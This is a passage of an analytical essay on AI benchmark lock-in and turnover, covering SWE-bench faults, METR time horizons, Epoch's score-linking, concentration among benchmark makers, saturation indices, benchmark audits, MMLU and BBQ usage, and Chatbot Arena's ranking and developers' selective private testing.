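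Sina reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken OpenAI's models on Pro just before the retraction, and that readers accused OpenAI of changing the exam paper because it could not bear to lose. A developer does have a reason to retire a test on which a rival leads, and OpenAI may well have chosen the timing deliberately, but the faults were real. Shi and colleagues found invalid reference solutions in Pro while converting it for Harbor. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed 113 of the 731 tasks before using the benchmark, based mostly on evidence from a separate public audit. That is about 15%, half of OpenAI's estimate, because the paper removed only tasks for which somebody had published specific evidence.

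### Weak lock-in and a persistent recipe

The evidence on how other developers responded is indirect. Sina's report calls Pro the industry's most widely used coding benchmark by July 2026, and readers were using it to compare xAI with OpenAI. But testers apparently kept running new models on Verified for months after OpenAI left, as its top score rose from 80.9% to 97%. By September vals.ai had archived Verified as saturated, and *Beyond Passing Tests* describes it as a "legacy anchor", useful mainly for comparison with earlier work.

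There are three possible explanations. Users may never have been strongly locked in to the benchmark, they may have stayed with it too long before the audit, or one influential firm may have led everyone else to switch.

Excess inertia requires a better alternative that users could have moved to together, so it fits only a short period. Until mid-2025, Verified still separated models well, as scores climbed from 33.2% into the seventies, so there was good reason to keep it. Inertia fits best in the six months before the audit, when progress slowed and Pro became available. Even then, moving together earlier might have brought little benefit, because Pro was probably less contaminated but may have had a larger share of broken tasks.

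OpenAI's verdict carried unusual weight because readers knew it had built Verified. But developers were already looking for a harder test because of saturation, and some would have moved anyway. OpenAI's retraction in July also did not lead developers to settle on a new common test. In October, when the software company Cognition introduced its own benchmark, it reported the results beside those from two others, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

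Weak lock-in is the best explanation. The hypothetical evaluator who was alone in abandoning a common method lost the benefit of nine other users, but OpenAI lost much less by leaving Verified. It could report Verified and Pro scores side by side for as long as it liked. Unlike a railway that abandons a shared gauge, it was not cut off when it stopped reporting Verified, because anybody with access to its models could still run them on that benchmark.

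The method for building these tests has outlasted any single test. Benchmark makers take finished fixes from GitHub and score models with the tests that came with them, which *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) calls "the dominant recipe". Pro was built this way and has the same faults, and newer tests such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live continue to add tasks of this kind. The recipe saves benchmark makers a great deal of work because programmers have already written the code, the descriptions and the tests. This advantage is more a saving in labor than a network effect, though shared software for running such tasks strengthens it.

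After the Pro audit, OpenAI called for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing. Such tasks address contamination, at least at first, but not saturation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reports that the strongest agents are already clustered at the top of leaderboards built from them.

Other researchers have chosen to repair existing tests. Besides the 618-task version of Pro, there is now a "SWE-Bench Pro Verified". *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of tests that demand too much, lists it as a reference. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard carry an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

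### The cost of starting a new series

One switching cost of leaving a benchmark is that users can no longer compare new scores with old ones. A reader who saw a leading model score over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 23% on SWE-Bench Pro could not tell how much of the drop came from harder tasks. Even if both scores were correct, the reader could not tell whether a new model tested only on Pro was better than an old one tested only on Verified.

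Even a new version of the same test can produce scores that aren't comparable with the old ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results for six models on its previous version and on the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter marking. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place among the six to last. Because the drops differ, adding a fixed number of points to the new scores would not convert them to the old scale.

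The direct way to keep scores comparable is to run old models on the new test. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* needed 3,495 scored runs to compare seven leading models, or about 500 each, so adding ten older models would take roughly 5,000 more. The developer of a new model has little reason to pay for this, since most of the benefit goes to readers and forecasters.

Repairing a test by removing tasks takes less work than replacing it. Suppose a model solved 500 of Pro's 731 tasks, or 68.4%, including 40 of the 113 that *One to More, More to One* removed. It then solved 460 of the remaining 618, or 74.4%. The score rose although the model did not change, so the two figures are not comparable. But anyone who recorded which tasks each model passed can recalculate the old scores without rerunning the models. If the repair rewrites tasks instead of removing them, someone has to rerun the models.

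### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to report results in a unit that is not tied to any particular set of tasks. METR, the evaluator that moved from Vivaria to Inspect, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

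METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit each model's results. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

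METR fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the horizons of earlier ones. METR can also add longer tasks without changing the unit. It did so in early 2026 because the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revision also removed some flawed tasks.

The unit stayed the same after this change, but the estimated pace of progress did not. Before the revision, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

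The longer set of tasks soon began to saturate too. It has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Too few tasks are hard enough to determine the upper part of the curve for the strongest models, so their results depend more on choices in the analysis. METR examined several of these choices in March 2026, often using Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

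| Change in the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Correcting a setting that had made the curves too flat | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks | Usually within 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0% to 60% possible |

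The curve used to estimate a model's time horizon can be fragile. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Removing a few careless failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper. The horizon was also lower on private tasks alone, almost entirely because that excluded a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of work.

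The estimated rate of progress is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time, since a rise from 2 hours to 4 would become a rise from 4.6 to 9.2, which is still one doubling. The doubling time could still be wrong if the errors differ between short and long tasks, for example because stronger professionals attempted the harder ones.

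The same proportional increase in human task time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

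In November 2026 METR reported results on new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. METR also added open-ended work that no program can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models do worse on such work than on coding. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon covering both coding and open-ended work would hide this difference.

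METR does not rely on its time horizon measure alone. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model on checkable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model efficiently and on information from Anthropic.

Maintaining the scale is expensive, and the cost rises as models become more capable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates the human time needed for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people attempting each task, the total is 3,200 hours, which would probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. Tasks twice as long would take twice as many hours.

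Other groups have used the same unit for their own tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model came close to saturating those tasks as well, so the estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK institute's estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. These figures share a unit with METR's horizons but describe different conditions and tasks.

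### Linking tests through shared models

An alternative needs no human times at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale using scores that already exist. They assume that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fix both by setting *D* to 0 and α to 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande.

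The dataset covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would hold 6,802 scores, but the dataset has 1,324, about a fifth. The method works because some models have scores on several benchmarks. The dataset excludes any model with scores on three or fewer.

In an invented example of the link, Model 1 took only the old test, Model 3 took only the new one, and Model 2 took both.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
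|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | Not run | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% | 1 |
| Model 3 | Not run | 50% | 2 |

Let α be 2 for both tests, and set the old test's difficulty at 0. Model 1 scored 50% on the old test, so its capability is also 0. Model 2 scored 88% on the old test, so its capability is 1. It scored 12% on the new test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 2. Model 3 scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 2. That is 2 units above Model 1, although the two have never taken the same test. The equation also predicts that Model 1 would score about 2% on the new test and Model 3 about 98% on the old one.

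One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes a value for α. If α were 1 for the new test, the same 12% score would put the test's difficulty at 3, and Model 3 would be 3 units ahead of Model 1 rather than 2 units ahead. A second shared model can show which value of α is correct. A model with a capability of 1.5 would score 27% on the new test with the original α and 18% with an α of 1.

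The shared models also have to take both tests while each test can still tell the models apart. In this example, raising a score from 50% to 51% on the old test adds 0.02 units of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.35, so a few lucky passes or broken tasks near the top can shift the whole link. Testers who kept running Verified after OpenAI dropped it provided the overlap that such a scale needs, but it was much less useful by the time scores reached 97%. So few models do well on the newest benchmarks that Ho and colleagues think they overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are.

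The result is a kind of converter for scores, which makes it easier to switch to a new benchmark. A developer can drop an old test and still compare its models with earlier ones, as long as somebody runs enough models on both tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind most of this work, runs many of those evaluations itself. But Ho and colleagues fit all models and benchmarks together, so new scores can change old estimates.

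Scores on the common scale can also be converted into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to models that had both a capability score, *C*, and a measured time horizon. It puts the horizon in minutes at about exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives roughly 181 minutes, while METR measured 137. The conversion is accurate enough to show a trend over several years but too rough to rank two similar models.

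### What a link cannot repair

Faults in one test can carry over when its scores are linked to another's. Suppose Model 2 scored 88% on the old test because it had seen some of the answers, and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its true capability would be 0.5, and the new test's difficulty and Model 3's capability would both be 1.5. The contaminated score therefore makes the progress from Model 1 to Model 3 look a third larger than it was, even though neither model had seen any answers. Broken tasks cause a similar distortion, because they can stop a model from reaching the 100% that the equation predicts.

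A single number also cannot show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Several Claude models also did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If the models used to link two tests' scores all come from one company, their particular strengths can distort the link. When SWE-bench Verified alone was used to predict METR's time horizons, the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

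Linking tests to a common scale also cannot make them resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from Epoch AI's version of the common scale with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios suggest that a buyer or regulator should not read a linked score as a forecast of what a model will do at work. They do not show that the scale ranks models in the wrong order, because Naam is comparing tidy test tasks with messier jobs.

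## Concentration and turnover across AI benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified lost its main backer eighteen months after its release, but one coding test may not be typical. One study of a wider set of benchmarks finds that a few institutions hold much of the influence over testing, which might suggest lock-in. But another finds that nearly half of a sample of prominent benchmarks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, which suggests that benchmarks become obsolete too quickly for lock-in to last.

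### Who makes the influential tests

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared the organisations that make AI models with those that make benchmarks. Their list of models came from Stanford University and covered 418 releases up to February 2025. Their list of benchmarks came from a public registry kept by the company Evidently AI, which held 248 in June 2025. They gave each benchmark an authority score:

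authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

They then split each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and totaled each institution's shares. One institution had about 31% of all authority, the next two had 9.4% and 8.3%, and the other 421 shared roughly half. By comparison, the most productive model maker produced about 17% of models. Google ranked first in a separate count of links between benchmarks, authors and institutions, followed by Microsoft and Stanford.

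Cebrian and colleagues summarise this inequality with a Gini coefficient of 0.89. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything.

Because the score uses the logarithm of citations, two benchmarks with 100 citations each count for about as much as one with 10,000. An institution therefore gains more authority by helping to make many modest tests than by making one famous test, so the score measures output as well as influence.

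### Concentration figures that conflict

Cebrian and colleagues also report a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the parties' squared shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal parties. They put the index for institutions at 0.042, but a single share of 31% contributes 0.31², or 0.096, more than twice that total. Another table in the same paper gives an index of 0.020 and a Gini coefficient of 0.675.

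| Reported figure | Same index as this many equal institutions | Largest share it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Top shares of 31%, 9.4% and 8.3% | 9 at most | 31% |
| Index of 0.042 | 24 | About 20% |
| Index of 0.020 | 50 | About 14% |

These figures cannot all describe the same distribution. One chart gives a Gini coefficient of 0.889 for countries, with the United States, China and the United Kingdom producing over 80% of benchmarks, so the headline 0.89 may be the figure for countries. Institution names could also affect the results. The researchers used a language model to identify where each author worked, and an institution's share can change depending on whether "Google" and "Google DeepMind" count as one.

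Authority is unequal by any of these figures, since 424 equal institutions would give an index of about 0.002. But the 31% share and the 0.89 are too uncertain to support an argument about lock-in. Concentration also shows no clear sign of growing. It is estimated to fall by about 14% a year, with a margin of error that includes no change.

### A simulation of dominance

To see what might cause concentration, Cebrian and colleagues simulated evaluators who arrive one at a time. Each newcomer occasionally publishes a new test, with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks an existing one. The chance of picking a particular test is proportional to

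*A*^1.5 × e^(−β*O*)

Here *A* is the test's accumulated authority and *O* is its "over-fit debt". Both rise by 1 with each use, and *O* fades while evaluators use other tests. The number β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests.

Suppose one test has an authority of 100, another has 25, and neither has any debt. The first has 80% of the authority but attracts 89% of newcomers, because raising authority to the power of 1.5 widens its lead. If the first test has a debt of 20 and β is 0.05, its share of newcomers falls to 75%.

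The researchers ran 10,000 arrivals under many combinations of the penalty and the rate of new tests. With almost no new tests, one test dominated however strong the penalty was. They report that once the chance of a new test reached about one in 10,000 per arrival, the concentration index fell below 0.2 and the penalty made little difference. In Arthur's model an early lead is permanent, but the model never introduces a third technology.

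The result is less secure than it appears because Cebrian and colleagues do not state how many tests each run starts with. If a run starts with one, that test dominates without newcomers only because there is no alternative. An index below 0.2 requires at least six tests, so the run would need about five new ones to fall that low. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 arrivals produces only one new test on average.

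The penalty also seems to matter more than the paper's summary suggests. If a new test with one use and no debt competes with a leader that has 500 uses and a debt of 500, evaluators pick the new test about once in 11,000 choices without the penalty. With β at 0.02, they pick it about two times in three. Under the stated rule, new tests can break a leader's dominance only if evaluators are also somewhat tired of the leader, though a mild aversion is enough.

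New benchmarks appear constantly, yet the measured data show that authority is concentrated. This is compatible with the simulation, because the simulation measures concentration across tests, while the data measure it across institutions. Suppose evaluators use 100 tests equally, and one institution made 31 of them while 69 others made one each. That institution has 31% of the authority, even though each test has only 1% of the use.

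Both findings can therefore be true, but only concentration across tests is directly relevant to lock-in. A laboratory that abandons one of Google's tests may well adopt another from Google. Large institutions also employ more researchers and are better known, which could explain their share without any network effect.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

The best-connected benchmark in that network is BIG-Bench, a very large test with hundreds of authors. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) left it out of their study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, because its leaderboard was too out of date. Papers can evidently keep citing a test long after developers stop competing on it.

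Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. Most were either tests that appeared at least five times in developers' reports or tests found by searching for highly cited papers.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce:

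*S* = e^(−*R*²)

*R* is the gap in scores divided by its standard error. An index near 1 means the gap is much smaller than its standard error. The researchers classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but the difference was modest and not statistically significant.

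The total depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the actual number, so that a few enormous tests do not distort the results. Suppose a 400-question test has a top score of 92% and a fifth-place score of 90%. Using the square root, 20, gives an index of 0.95, or very high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.38, which is only moderate. When the researchers tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

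The index also doesn't measure whether models have mastered a test. Five models that all score about 30% on a very hard test would get a high index too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

After allowing for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no clear link between a benchmark's saturation and its popularity, measured by citations and appearances in developers' reports. With 60 benchmarks, they could have missed a modest effect. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a form of path dependence in which benchmarks and particular types of models reinforce each other. Such a loop could entrench a benchmark while helping models to master it, so popular benchmarks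 might be expected to saturate more often.

Saturation weakens lock-in, as in the case of the ten evaluators, but it does not by itself produce a better test.

### What a replacement costs

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacing worn-out tests becomes more expensive as models improve. In their model, a question is informative only if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because all models pass much easier questions and fail much harder ones. Useful questions must therefore get harder over time, and fewer people can write them.

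The model assumes that cost rises faster than difficulty. For example, if a question cost $100 times the square of its difficulty, doubling the difficulty from 10 to 20 would raise the cost from $10,000 to $40,000.

The second problem is that whoever pays for a test gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a new test would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million in total to the people who read its scores. If its maker can capture only a fifth of that value, or $600,000, the test will not pay for itself. The ten hypothetical evaluators had the same problem paying for a converter.

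The evidence on cost is weaker than the argument. Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These workers usually earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the idea that the right experts are scarce, though micro1 has a commercial interest in that idea. The pay data do not show that the cost of a useful test has risen as AI systems have improved, which is an assumption of the model.

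A question can also be hard for a model without being hard for a person. The questions in Google's *Humanity's First Exam* take no rare expertise to answer, but the best models already get nearly all of them right on a single try. METR's time-horizon tasks fit the argument better because longer tasks cost more.

If replacement costs do rise, people may keep using a worn-out test because nobody has paid for a successor, and the test would then persist without a network effect. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding, with questions kept secret while they are in use and open rules about who writes and checks them. Secrecy may not help much with saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, but they had only four private ones to compare.

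### Faults in tests that developers share

Cheap tests may also be poor ones. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took some of the benchmarks from the 2026 release reports of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax), keeping those that appeared in at least two reports and fell within the audit's scope. The others came from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference.

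The audit found a major fault in 25.7% of tasks, meaning that even an expert could not reliably tell from the instructions what would count as a correct answer. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The overall rate includes many academic tests, so it is not the rate for the tests that developers share. Results for some of the better-known tests varied widely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks audited | Major faults |
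|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 60 | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 2.5% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions with images | 501 | 12.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer | 369 | 16.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 500 | 27.4% |

These are estimates, because the auditing software misses some real faults and reports some false ones. Wang and colleagues found that it caught 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. About 58% of its findings closely matched the maintainers' list, though some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 21 tasks, compared with the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found.

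As with SWE-bench Verified, faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam may lower the highest score a model can reach. If models cannot score on those questions, the audit's estimate implies a ceiling of about 73%, which would put a model scoring 65% about 8 points below the maximum rather than 35.

The audit does not show that users are locked in to these tests, because developers who chose them may not have known about the faults. Tests that people kept using after their weaknesses were known are a better place to look for harmful lock-in.

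### Whether developers still use MMLU

MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, was for years the usual measure of a language model's general knowledge. Its main weakness is saturation, as several leading models have scored above 90%. Sources disagree on whether leading developers still report it.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) says that frontier developers have stopped publishing MMLU scores. Its evidence is that, in August 2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max had no published MMLU score. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists MMLU for seven of eleven major releases between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

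The difference in dates explains at least part of the conflict, since none of the models in the August survey is on the earlier list. Naming may also explain some of it. Desai and colleagues list the harder MMLU-Pro separately for GPT-5.4, but their label "MMLU" could still cover translated or otherwise altered versions. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that the original MMLU had dropped out of the leading models' reports by mid-2026, while at least one variant remained in use. Claude Opus 5, for example, has a reported score of 91.6% on MMLU-Pro.

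Developers outside the frontier still use the original MMLU. The Indian company Sarvam AI, for example, reports 90.6% on it for its largest model, along with 81.7% on MMLU-Pro. A test that no longer separates the leading models can still help a developer show that it has reached a familiar standard.

Developers who kept reporting only MMLU after MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024 had an alternative that better distinguished between models. The harm was probably small, because they could publish both scores and readers could compare models on other tests. MMLU-Pro is also close to saturation, as a score of 91.6% leaves little room for improvement.

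### BBQ and the missing alternative

BBQ is a stronger candidate for harmful lock-in. Published in 2022, it measures social bias with short passages and multiple-choice questions. In one passage, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage does not give the answer, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

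Desai and colleagues tested for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranking the models on each. Two tests that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. Rankings by BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023, so developers could have known about the weakness when they prepared their recent releases.

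Three of the eleven model releases that Desai and colleagues list still used BBQ. The GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 releases used its accuracy score as their only bias benchmark, and the Claude Opus 4.6 release used it as one of two. The other eight apparently included no bias benchmark. BBQ therefore dominates bias testing among these releases, but only two companies appear to report any results.

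Other bias tests were available and inexpensive to run. But lock-in is harmful only if a better alternative exists, and nobody has established which test is better. Pairs of bias tests often ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders. One alternative, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, then compares the predictions across groups. Its rankings matched those of knowledge tests more closely than those of other bias tests.

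Scores seemed to depend more on the test's format than on the type of bias. A single benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias agreed with each other far more closely than two benchmarks' scores for gender bias did. A developer that switched from BBQ to a rival might therefore only exchange one test's peculiarities for another's. Bias may also have several distinct parts, in which case developers need several tests.

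Developers have kept using BBQ despite a known weakness, but the evidence doesn't show that they passed over a better benchmark. It also gives little reason to attribute BBQ's continued use to a network effect, since readers can compare so few companies on it. Developers may keep it mainly to compare new models with their own earlier ones, and losing that comparison would be a switching cost.

AI companies probably also have less reason to replace a safety test than a test of ability. A company with a more capable model wants a benchmark that shows the improvement, which a saturated one can't do. A near-perfect score on a bias test is good publicity, and a harder or more accurate test might only make the model look worse.

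Checking whether a new bias test is better would take fairly little work. Desai and colleagues have published the models' answers and scores, so its maker could run it on some of the same models and see whether it ranks them like other bias tests or like tests of reasoning. Agreement with the existing bias tests would still be weak evidence, because those tests agree so little with each other.

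## Chatbot Arena: a shared leaderboard and selective use of it

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and their votes rank the models, so developers have no fixed questions to study. It is probably the best-known test that AI developers share, and critics have documented in detail how developers can use it selectively.

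### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor casts them before seeing the names.

A simple count of wins would flatter a model that met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, π, and predicts that

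P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. Suppose model A has 1,450 points and model B has 1,400. A's strength is then 10^(50/400), or 1.33 times B's, so voters should prefer A's answer in 1.33/2.33, or 57%, of their contests.

Arena can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as they have opponents in common. This works only if conditions stay much the same. But prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that Arena retired early has a score based on a different mix of questions from that of later models.

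Arena also has to filter votes and correct for biases in them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that removing repeated prompts discards about 10% of votes, and that another filter removes votes from conversations in which users tried to identify the model. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to its calculation to correct for both biases.

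### Why voters and developers attract each other

Voters get free use of commercial models, and sometimes early access to unreleased ones under codenames, while developers get feedback and a public rank. Each new model gives people another reason to visit, and each new voter helps the ranking settle sooner, so the indirect network effect runs in both directions. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts Arena's monthly users at more than 5 million in 2025, up from 800,000 a year earlier. Google's image model "nano-banana" alone brought in so many image requests in 2025 that Arena had to filter misplaced ones out of another leaderboard.

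Press attention makes it hard for a developer to stay off Arena. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as influencing funding, product launches and publicity. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. A developer missing from the leaderboard may have to explain its absence to investors and reporters.

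Nobody seems to have measured how much of Arena's growth came from these effects. Free access to expensive models would attract visitors anyway, and Arena compared open-ended answers to new questions, which multiple-choice tests could not do. Developers also gave up little by joining, because they could keep reporting results from every other test.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

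Their main finding was that a developer could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see their scores, and release only the one it preferred. The public leaderboard then showed only that variant's score. To find out who was doing this, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding.

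Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are estimates. The search also coincided with the run-up to Meta's launch, and other developers may have tested just as heavily at other times.

Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had tested for xAI or OpenAI. The same rules still favour developers that have many variants and know they can enter them.

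### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true rating is 1,200 and a developer privately tests several identical copies. After 1,000 votes per copy against equally strong opponents, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest score will on average be above 1,200.

| Private tests of the same model | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,209 |
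| 10 | 1,217 |
| 27 | 1,222 |

If the weaker model and a rival with a true rating of 1,210 each take the test once, the weaker model scores higher about 26% of the time. If the weaker model's developer instead publishes the best of ten scores while the rival still takes the test once, the weaker model scores higher about 70% of the time, even though its users get the same model.

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from that noise.

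The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. In Singh and colleagues' main simulation, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good.

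The larger figure requires variants that differ in real strength, as they sometimes do. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere considered strong candidates for release scored 1,059 and 1,097, though again with wide margins of error. Arena argues that it provides a service by helping developers find their best model, and users may well benefit when the difference is real. But the chosen model is the one Arena's voters like best, and it may not work best elsewhere.

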